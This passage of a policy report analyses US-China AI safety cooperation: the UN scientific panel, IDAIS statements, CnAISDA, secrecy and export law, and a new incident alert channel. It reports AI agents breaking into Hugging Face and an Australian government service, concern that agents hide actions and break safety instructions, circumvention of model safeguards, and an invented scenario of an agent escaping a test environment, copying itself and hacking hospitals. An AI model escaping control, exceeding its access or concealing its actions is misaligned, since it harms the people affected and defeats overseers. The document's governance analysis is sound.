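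The panel's mandate keeps members away from much of this danger. The United Nations' *FAQ* says that the panel covers only non-military AI and bases its assessments on existing research, and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. Tony Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such arrangements are difficult because governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible.

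The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's members warned that by the time the evidence on a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Secrecy lengthens this delay, because a panel that summarises existing research has to wait for it to be published.

The panel's first thematic brief shows that it can assess an incident once the incident is public. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 21 September, the panel had released an assessment, which the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises. The members found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. They were more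 concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

The panel is not a regulator and cannot demand a company's records. If agents at a Chinese developer escaped a test environment but reached nobody else's systems, the panel might have nothing to assess, and the same could happen with an American developer. The OpenAI incident had a victim outside the company, which made it much harder to keep private.

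The two assessments also define loss of control differently. The UN panel uses the term for cases where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The glossary of the International AI Safety Report describes systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An agent that ignored its operators for an hour before they shut it down might count under the UN definition but probably not under the report's.

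### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

IDAIS brings Chinese and Western scientists together to agree on public statements. At Oxford in October 2023, the signatories called for coordinated global action to prevent uncontrolled development of frontier AI. The Beijing meeting of March 2024 produced a statement on red lines, and participants in Venice later that year raised research on ways to verify claims about AI systems. The London statement of April 2026 called for testing before release.

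The Chinese signatories are prominent and well connected. Besides Yao and Zhang, who helped found the series, they include Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council. Xue signed two of the first three statements, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

Signing meant publicly supporting an opinion. It did not require a scientist, then or later, to reveal how many chips a laboratory had, what an unreleased model could do or whether any model had crossed one of the red lines. The signatories wanted governments and developers to do more testing and checking, but they signed as individuals and could not commit a ministry or a company to it.

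These scientists seem able to express even strong opinions about catastrophic risk safely. At a large AI conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". President Xi Jinping had recently praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter. A young engineer at a private company might not feel as free to speak, so the signatures are weak evidence about what less protected people can say.

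A red line also requires someone to measure how close models are to it. Chinese institutes have published some of these measurements for released models, including tests of self-replication. Measurements of unreleased models are not public, and a signatory may be unable to share them. Scientists can therefore agree publicly that no AI system should copy itself without permission, but may be unable to tell each other if an unreleased system in their own country has done so.

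Contributors to a research agenda need to share even less information. More than 100 experts contributed to the Singapore Consensus of 2025, a list of priorities for AI safety research, and Xue and Zhang both sat on its drafting committee, according to *AI Safety in China #21*. The participants had to agree on which questions deserved work, but they did not have to answer them.

### Which research rivals could share

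Chinese and American scientists already do a good deal of research together. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American papers on the subject still have no foreign author. The figures come from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which analyses what rival countries risk by working together.

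They identify four risks:

- **Advancing dangerous capabilities worldwide.** Safety research sometimes makes models more useful. Training a model on human feedback, for instance, can improve both its safety and its performance.
- **Helping a rival catch up.** The country that is ahead may give away knowledge or resources that its rival lacks.
- **Exposing other sensitive information.** Researchers who want to estimate how much damage AI could do to a power grid may need to know how the grid works.
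- **Giving a partner the chance to do harm.** A partner could hide a backdoor in shared software, or misuse shared computers.

Bucknall and colleagues then apply these risks to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main concern | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security systems; a partner may hide a backdoor | Less challenging |
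| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Countries may steer standards to their own advantage | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing cluster | Partners may use it to build stronger or harmful systems | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Jointly testing a model's hacking ability | Test methods may help a rival improve its models or reveal sensitive knowledge | More challenging |

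Verification rates well in this analysis because it confirms an existing claim. A tool that checks how much compute a developer used, for example, does not make anyone's AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so that observers could see little beyond what both sides had agreed to. To reduce the risk of backdoors in verification tools, the researchers suggest developing them openly and paying outsiders who find flaws.

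Protocols are easier because they consist mostly of what everyone already knows. Countries can even develop them separately. In December 2024, a few months after companies made international safety commitments in Seoul, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, made their own through a Chinese industry alliance, and neither group needed the other's secrets to do so.

Evaluations are harder because a good test is designed to bring out a model's best performance. The instruction to "think step by step" began as a way of prompting models and greatly improved their results on many tasks. A tester who shares a similar technique with a rival may help the rival improve its own models. Yet Bucknall and colleagues think some evaluations, such as tests for false or biased content, carry little risk, and they do not advise against working on the two harder areas.

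The authors based their ranking on reasoning about each area, not on a record of projects that succeeded or failed. They all work at Western institutions, and their examples of existing safeguards include American export lists and investment screening. They consider sensitive information in general, but not how Chinese law would treat it.

### Verification and evaluation under Chinese rules

Suppose researchers at Oxford and Tsinghua want to build a tool that checks whether a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations. They can develop the method and test it on a small university cluster with little risk under secrecy law, if the work uses no classified funding or data. The Tsinghua researchers may need a secrecy review before they publish.

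The difficulty starts when researchers want to test the verification tool on a real frontier developer's cluster. The company would first have to declare something about its training run for the tool to verify, such as the number of chips and how long they ran. Many Chinese developers keep these figures private. Even if the company agreed to share them, the figures might count as intelligence under Chinese law.

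The tool could reveal less by answering only "above" or "below" a threshold. But if the foreign partner may choose the threshold and repeat the question, each answer can halve the remaining range, and ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. The partners would therefore need to fix one threshold in advance, much as the Open Skies Treaty fixed the resolution of the sensors.

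If the cluster belonged to a state laboratory doing classified work, the trial would probably be impossible, because Chinese rules bar scientific secrets from joint research. Visiting an unclassified part of the same site could still be a problem, because inspectors might see how the building is guarded or what equipment is next door. Bucknall and colleagues mention hardware checks that might work without knowledge of the chip's design, but these would not prevent inspectors from seeing the rest of the building.

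A joint evaluation, which they consider harder, could be much easier under Chinese law. For example, the same two teams could download Kimi K3 and run a published hacking test on it. The model and the test are both public, so the Chinese team would mainly have to be careful with any new findings, such as a flaw in software used by a Chinese ministry.

Outside testers need access from the developer to test an unreleased model. OpenAI gave the American and British safety institutes access to o1 for joint testing before its release in 2024. If a Chinese developer gave foreign testers similar access, the score itself could count as intelligence. Bucknall and colleagues note early work on secure testing environments that keep the test questions private. Both sides would still learn the score in such an environment.

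The ranking of projects is therefore different under Chinese secrecy law. Testing a verification tool at a working data centre could be riskier for the Chinese participants than evaluating a downloaded model, because the law depends on whether the facts are public and who holds them. Evaluations still raise strategic concerns, and an American official might object to sharing a better way to bring out a model's hacking ability. Projects that are acceptable on both legal and strategic grounds are likely to be modest, such as checking whether existing safety tests give reliable results on models that anyone can download.

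### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests models and works with foreign counterparts. China's closest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people for their account of the association as it stood in June 2025.

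CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. One of these two bodies, CAICT, runs safety evaluations. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had little previous connection to AI safety. It does some work in the military industry, including what it describes as testing services.

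The association's official standing is unclear. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who publicly announced it, wrote that it was "established with government support", but Singer and colleagues could not determine which ministry was behind it. It appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Its website was only in English. The British institute, by comparison, began with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff.

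CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and, to a lesser extent, advises the government. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it tested models itself, so it had no results of its own to share. Several of its members have results, and the association can share any they have published.

Sharing unpublished results would require permission from the company or public authority that controls them. Nothing published about CnAISDA suggests that it can give this permission on a member's behalf. A foreign institute that asked CnAISDA for a test score would probably have to wait while CnAISDA asked for permission.

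The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris is more ambitious. It proposes that the international community should keep "abreast of the potentially most advanced AI systems" and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. It also calls for early warning thresholds for systems that could cause a catastrophe. Carrying out either proposal properly would require non-public information about models still in development. But the document's passages directly about sharing information mention safety standards, regulations, and research and development, not test scores or incidents. It also sets out no procedure for approving the release of a warning that contains secrets.

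CnAISDA describes itself as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes, but China was not a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States first chaired. The network has run joint pilot tests using software from Britain and Singapore. CnAISDA may have chosen its English name to avoid confusion with the network, since the Chinese word it translates as "association" literally means "network".

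Singer and colleagues expected American institutions to be reluctant partners, partly because Washington had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List. They thought Britain and Singapore were more promising. Britain's institute had already contacted Chinese organisations, and the two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in May 2025, although the Chinese summary gave few details and Britain had published none by the end of that month. Singapore had gone further by working with the Beijing academy on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The academy does its own testing, so working with it is probably a better way to get actual results than working with an association that has to ask its members for them.

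## The official US-China AI dialogue and its incident alert channel

CnAISDA does not appear able to approve the disclosure of its members' secrets to foreigners, but the Chinese government can. In September 2026 the government agreed with the United States to set up a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, which gives it a new reason to decide how it would approve such disclosures. Neither government has published who would run this incident alert channel, which incidents it covers or what a warning would contain.

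### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of how the two governments handle AI, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Six months later in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed.

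President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the visit, but Asia Society notes that Washington issued no parallel statement. Fudan University credited the visit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

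The next step came during trade talks in New York on 20 September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, mentioned AI in a single sentence. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the exchange the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

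Both governments announced the dialogue and the alert channel in separate statements at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week. The lack of a joint statement may be why some reports said the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

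### Whether the dialogue has met, and what both sides confirmed

Both governments seem to count the New York exchange as a session of the new dialogue, since their September statements referred to the "next exchange". There is no good evidence of a second session. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Gilad Abiri, 2026), an opinion article in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the next dialogue as due that month. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may have treated the summit as the November exchange, but neither government appears to have said so.

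The known participants are the senior officials who ran the trade talks. Neither side has named a standing AI delegation or published an agenda, minutes or a definition of an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who staffs the channel or what either government should do after an alert.

One reason may be a lack of time in September. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations said the schedule had been very tight and that the two countries planned to discuss specific questions in November. The remark appears in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster.

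The two governments' accounts overlap less than headlines suggest. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both September statements, and the table combines these with later remarks.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Next exchange | "By November" | "In November" |
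| Name of the technology | Both sides will call it "super intelligence" (SI) | Uses "AI" throughout |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications | Not in the published reports of the American statement | Agreed to sign one |
| Sharing methods for testing models before release | Bessent expects it | Not in the public summary |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | AI should always stay under human control; no mention of the military |

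The difference in names could affect which incidents a future agreement covers. "Super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but Trump uses it as a new name for AI in general. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to the term. If Chinese officials never accepted it, they could argue that a text about "SI incidents" does not cover an accident with an ordinary model.

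The military understanding is the least certain item. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions from the same interview. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human. A ship's defence system that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for a sailor would violate the first version, but probably not the other two.

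The main Chinese account of the meeting is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In the Russian-language version, Xi says the two countries should work together to prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it, because Xi was urging a general aim and did not mention weapons. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

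The 2024 Lima statement is narrower, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but firmer, because both presidents endorsed the same sentence.

### Why an alert reveals more than a pledge

A government can promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons without revealing secrets about its weapons, the computers in its command system, or the steps those computers carry out. This lack of disclosure also makes the promise hard to verify.

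Every genuine alert discloses a non-public fact, if only that a serious incident has happened. To be useful, it must also give some information about where the danger is and how to stop it. The recipient will then ask questions, and refusing to answer some of them may also reveal information.

If the two governments agreed on thresholds for reporting incidents, a lack of alerts would also be informative. For example, if both promised to report every time a model escaped from a test, a year without alerts would amount to a claim that no model had escaped. A government that later admitted to an escape would have to explain why it had not reported it. There is currently no public threshold, so either government can stay silent without breaking a known promise.

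In the Chinese article about the November agenda, 玉渊谭天 asks which incidents the two countries must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what happens if one fails to comply. It argues that without reports there would be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. That record would also document each country's failures, so this version of the channel would require far more disclosure than an emergency telephone line.

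### An invented escape from a Chinese laboratory

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model in an isolated computer environment. An AI agent based on the model escapes through an unknown flaw in widely used server software. It finds login details for a Chinese cloud service, uses them to run copies of itself, and breaks into the networks of several American hospitals, all without being told to.

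American officials would need some facts urgently and could do without others.

| Information | Why the Americans would need it | Chinese legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent escaped at a stated time, and nobody ordered the break-ins | To avoid mistaking an accident for a state attack | Could count as intelligence because it is non-public and bears on security |
| Network addresses and accounts that the agent is using | To find and block it | Same, though the hospitals may see many of the addresses themselves |
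| The software flaw | To repair systems that it has not yet reached | Could count as intelligence, and separate rules restrict sharing unknown flaws |
| What the agent can do, such as copy itself | To judge whether shutting down one server is enough | Comes close to disclosing the unreleased model's capabilities |
| Whether the company can stop the agent, and whom to call | To coordinate the response | Mainly a matter for the company, unless state bodies are involved |
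| How the company trained the model and on how many chips | Not needed in the first hours | Commercial secret, and possibly intelligence |

A useful first warning could therefore leave out most of what Chinese developers normally keep private, such as the model's parameters, its full test scores and the size of the company's cluster. The software flaw is harder to leave out because other hospitals would remain exposed to it. China's 2021 rules on security flaws in network products generally bar people from sharing undisclosed flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. If the maker is American, the company could warn the maker directly, but a fix might take days.

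None of these facts is automatically a state secret. But if the model was part of a classified project, or if the agent also entered a Chinese ministry's network, details of the project or the intrusion could be state secrets. A regulator's own record of the escape could be a work secret.

An escape of this kind may not be on any scope list. The procedure for unlisted matters would then allow officials four weeks to decide its classification, though they could decide within an hour.

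Nobody outside the government knows who would have to authorise the warning. The company could report the escape to Chinese regulators without disclosing anything to foreigners, so this step carries little risk under secrecy law. Several agencies would then have an interest:

- the Cyberspace Administration, which clears generative AI services for release
- the industry ministry, which handles technical standards and industrial policy
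- the public security ministry, which investigates cybercrime
- the Ministry of State Security, which would ask whether a foreign power could exploit the information

The commerce ministry or He Lifeng's trade team might send the message, since the dialogue sits under the trade mechanism. But Asia Society points out that the commerce and foreign ministries have no authority to align the security, military and industrial bodies. If those bodies disagreed, the decision would probably go to the top leadership. Warnings from the Cyberspace Administration may reach those leaders quickly, because Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds a senior position in the party commission that oversees it.

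The following timetable is as invented as the incident, but it shows how ordinary steps could add up.

| Hours after the escape | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent leaves the test environment |
| 6 | Engineers notice unusual network traffic |
| 10 | They confirm that their model is responsible |
| 16 | The company reports to a regulator |
| 20 | An American hospital detects the break-in and traces it to China |
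| 28 | The regulator's technical experts confirm the report |
| 40 | The security agencies agree on what a warning may contain |
| 46 | Senior leaders approve the warning, and officials send it |

The warning arrives 26 hours after the hospital detects the break-in. By then, American officials may have concluded that China is attacking hospitals, and the warning may look like an excuse. If Chinese officials had been able to send a two-sentence notice when the company reported the incident at hour 16, it would have arrived four hours before the hospital noticed anything. It would also have been more believable, because an attacker has little reason to announce an attack that the victim has not yet found.

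Secrecy law would cause only part of this delay. The company spends six hours deciding to report, perhaps because managers hope to contain the agent first or fear punishment. The regulator spends another 12 hours checking that the report is true, since a false alarm would be embarrassing. The delay most clearly due to secrecy is the 12 hours that the security agencies take, though they might spend some of that time arguing over who is in charge.

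### The same escape from an American laboratory

EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, a model from the American company OpenAI got into non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's individual records had been accessed.

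If the victim were a Chinese hospital, the US government might struggle to send a warning because it might not know about the escape. Its main testing body for advanced models, CAISI, has only voluntary arrangements with the leading laboratories. An executive order of June 2026 also only encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to the most capable models before release. Any delay would therefore probably start with the company's decision about whom to tell.

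American officials would then face some of the same questions as their Chinese counterparts. The National Security Agency both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it might want to keep the software flaw secret. The June order's test for which models count as especially capable is also classified, and telling Beijing that the escaped model had passed it would reveal something about the threshold. American export controls and company confidentiality could restrict further technical details.

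Treasury would probably have to bring these agencies together because Bessent leads the dialogue. Asia Society says that Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI and that Bessent's small staff will be stretched.

### Expertise without authority

These delays illustrate Asia Society's main argument that the people who understand the models lack authority, and those with authority lack the expertise to judge them. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap", a phrase Xiao Qian also used. The study argues that to reach agreements that work, a government needs to combine technical testing, power over national security, knowledge of industrial policy, diplomacy and access to its leaders. Neither government has an institution that combines all five.

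In the United States, CAISI has the most experience in testing frontier models, but it cannot license a model or stop its release. It is also politically weak. The White House pushed out its new director in April 2026, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. The Energy Department and its nuclear security agency have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret environment since April 2024, but their expertise is narrow. The security agencies have much more power than CAISI but less practice interpreting test results.

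China's powers are just as scattered, and no single body both specialises in evaluating frontier risks and has authority over the ministries involved. CnAISDA is an awkward counterpart to CAISI because it is a network whose members do the testing. The study expresses hope that the dialogue will push Beijing to give a few of those members a stronger official role.

The study's main evidence is the Geneva channel. It attributes the channel's end primarily to staffing by diplomats and security generalists, without institutions that had both technical skill and authority over frontier models. This may be right, but a new American president had also taken office, and new administrations often drop their predecessors' projects. One failed channel is not enough evidence to distinguish the two explanations. The study limits its own claim by treating distrust and competition as fundamental, and bureaucracy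 as the reason agreements may fail even when leaders want them.

According to the study, leaders who endorse talks without building the institutions behind them get "a channel rather than a process". The September talks fit this argument fairly well. Two trade delegations set up a channel for incidents that they were not equipped to assess, and neither side announced a technical counterpart.

The gap in expertise matters less for a short emergency notice than for the rest of the dialogue. In the Hangzhou case, the company's engineers already know that their model escaped. An official needs the authority to pass this on, but does not need to understand how the model works. Expertise is essential when the governments try to agree in advance which escapes are serious, or when the Americans have to decide whether to believe the message.

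The choice of subject may be a bigger problem. Asia Society suggests that biological and nuclear misuse could be the easiest early topics, because neither country wants those capabilities to spread. It considers cyber operations particularly sensitive, given American accusations of Chinese hacking and theft. Yet most incidents that call for a warning within hours would probably involve computer networks, so the alert channel would begin with one of the hardest subjects.

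### Whether official approval removes the legal risk

Official approval should remove most of the legal risk for the person who sends a warning. Article 111 of the Criminal Law covers only unlawful disclosure, and an official who passes on what the competent authorities have cleared is acting lawfully. The Hangzhou engineers would also be safer, since they would report only to their own government. A researcher who learned of the same escape and mentioned it at a Track II meeting would not have this protection.

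However, approval covers only the information that the authorities have cleared. For example, American experts on a call arranged through the channel might ask the company's chief engineer whether the agent could have found the flaw without help. The answer would reveal a lot about the unreleased model. If nobody has cleared that answer, the engineer is in much the same position as at an unofficial dialogue, except that officials from both countries are listening.

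The approval also has to come from the right body. The company's consent covers only its commercial secrets, and a regulator may be unable to clear facts that belong to the military. Sharing any state secret in the warning would normally require a secrecy agreement with the recipient. The two governments could sign a general agreement beforehand, but they have not announced one.

Part of the risk therefore moves to the officials who approve the text. They are less likely than an engineer to go to prison for an honest mistake, because deciding what to release is their job. But if the Americans used the warning to find and sanction the company, superiors could blame the official who signed it. As with doubtful facts in ordinary talks, delay is safer for the official, because nobody outside would know if the warning had been held back for a day.

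Political support from Xi would help, and he has given some by agreeing to the channel. But officials on night duty would still need standing instructions on which facts they may send through it, and such instructions either do not exist yet or are not public.

### What each side wants from the channel

American and Chinese supporters describe the dialogue's purpose in similar terms. In a speech reported by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Beijing called it an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that named contacts, an agreed way of classifying incidents and emergency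 procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

Xiao Qian argues for cooperating despite distrust because of the same danger, that a suspicious rival will mistake an accident for an attack. On this view, distrust is a reason to have the channel. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, instead told Lim and Kok that substance would come "only after mutual trust is built".

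Both can be right about different parts of the dialogue. Two rivals can exchange a short notice about an accident that is hurting one of them without much trust, because the victim can check some of the notice. They would need considerably more trust to discuss AI weapons or compare tests of unreleased models.

An earlier crisis gives reason to doubt that the channel will work. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts because nobody answered, a problem that a better line alone would not have fixed. Manoj Harjani, a Singaporean researcher, thought the two countries could easily set up the new channel but questioned whether they would use it effectively. He also doubted that it would slow their competition. Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department had moved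 to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres.

In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche wrote that the countries lack something more basic, namely shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and a common understanding of how to respond. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warned that distrust could hinder even those.

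Abiri accepts the channel as a good first step but objects that it only helps once something has gone wrong. He wants the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's expected exchange of testing methods is close to this, but Trump has said he is reluctant to add new safeguards because he wants to preserve the American lead.

Another view is that talks mainly produce intelligence, which is partly why Jeannette Chu, the former export control attaché, valued them. An alert could be a very good source of it. American analysts would learn from the Hangzhou warning that an unreleased Chinese model can find unknown software flaws and copy itself. No Chinese participant in an unofficial dialogue could safely tell them that. Beijing would learn as much from an American warning.

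Either government could also misuse the channel. It might send a false alarm to see how the other side reacts, or blame a deliberate attack on a runaway model. Sharing technical details quickly would make such a lie harder, because the victim could compare them with its own records, but officials would be slowest to release those details.

How much intelligence an alert reveals depends on where the incident happens. Once the agent is inside American hospitals, investigators there will discover many of its abilities, so China loses little by sending a warning and may avoid a dangerous misunderstanding. If the engineers catch the agent while it is still on the company's own network, Washington would learn something from a warning that it couldn't learn otherwise. Beijing would therefore have less reason to report this near miss than an incident in American hospitals, even though foreign laboratories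 could learn the most from it because they would still have time to check their own test environments.

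## American export controls and company confidentiality

American engineers who caught an escaped AI agent on their company's network could not freely tell a Chinese colleague about it either. Their employer would probably forbid it, and US export law might too if they explained how the agent's hacking tools worked.

### How export rules apply to a conversation

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main US export rules, the Export Administration Regulations. They cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, an American releases technology by sharing it with a foreigner in conversation or writing, in the United States or abroad, or by letting a foreigner inspect equipment that reveals it.

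Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is called a deemed export. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, it counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not apply to US permanent residents or certain protected people. An American may therefore explain a controlled process to a Chinese citizen with a green card, but may need a licence to explain it to a Chinese citizen who is visiting.

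To find out whether a remark needs a licence, an American has to work through four questions:

1. Is it technology or source code at all? A chip count, a test score or an opinion on a draft law usually isn't, because nobody can build or operate anything with it.
2. Is it already public, or does it come from research that the scientists intend to publish? If so, the rules generally don't apply.
3. Does the Commerce Control List restrict it for China? This list is public and includes, for example, know-how for making advanced chips.
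4. Who is listening, and what will they use it for? Telling some Chinese organisations about technology can require a licence even if the technology is not on the list.

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* sets out the exclusion for public information, which covers technology that anyone can get from a library, a website or a conference open to the interested public. A Track II dialogue is not open because the organisers choose the guests. Under guidance from IEEE, an engineers' association, a meeting is also not open if attendees may not take notes. An American can repeat a published method at a closed meeting, but presenting a new technical explanation there does not make it public.

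University scientists benefit from a second exclusion. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes results that researchers intend to publish from the export rules, even before publication. A Stanford scientist could therefore tell a Tsinghua colleague about an unpublished way of detecting deception in AI models, while a Tsinghua scientist whose work falls under China's secrecy rules for science would need a review before doing the same.

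Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* tells staff at the government-funded laboratory that they lose the American exclusion if a sponsor must approve their publications or if they accept limits on the nationality of their team. The exclusion also ends when a researcher or company decides to keep a result private.

If a safety research team finds a way to remove a model's safeguards and decides that the method is too dangerous to publish, the method may become subject to export rules. The team would then have to check the control list before explaining the method to a Chinese developer whose models have the same weakness.

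Warnings about software flaws are easier to share. The US export controls on technology for hacking tools exempt "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it. China's rules on undisclosed flaws are stricter.

### Talking to people from listed organisations

The Entity List affects the answer to the fourth question. BIS's *Huawei Entity Listing FAQs* (2020) explain that sending Huawei any item subject to the export rules requires a licence, even technology that could go to most other Chinese companies without one. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025) note that restrictions on some other listed organisations are narrower. An American therefore has to look up each listed employer separately.

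Another rule would extend the restrictions to many companies that listed organisations own. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule suspended until 10 January 2027. Anyone now planning a dialogue for the spring cannot be sure which Chinese companies the restrictions will cover by then.

The listing of Huawei in May 2019 showed how such rules can keep people from saying things that are lawful. Huawei's engineers sat on the international committees that write technical standards. American companies worried that an ordinary technical remark might break the rules, so some limited their participation or stayed away, according to CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities*. BIS published advice that August, then replaced it with a rule removing some of the licence requirements. BIS explained in the rule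 that the presence of a listed organisation does not change whether technology is subject to the regulations.

The companies' caution resembles that of a Chinese scientist who cannot check a scope list. But the American companies could complain openly, and the government changed the rule.

### Which rules on AI models are in force

As of early December 2026, no published US rule appears to require a licence specifically for sharing an AI model or its parameters. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had required licences to export the parameters of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule formally removed the control on 19 November 2026.

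Before that, the government had briefly restricted two models by letter. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order followed reports that researchers had got around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

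The restrictions did not last long. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). A letter of 30 June ended the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, including for deemed exports (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

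Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the power to issue the first letter. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, and that this advice was still on its website. Withdrawing the order did not settle the question, and Commerce could send another such letter. Because it would be addressed to one company, other Americans at a dialogue might not know about it.

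Companies may also restrict access to a model without a government order. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. If a Chinese scientist asked why foreigners could not use the model yet, an OpenAI employee might have to refuse to answer, even though no export rule required the refusal.

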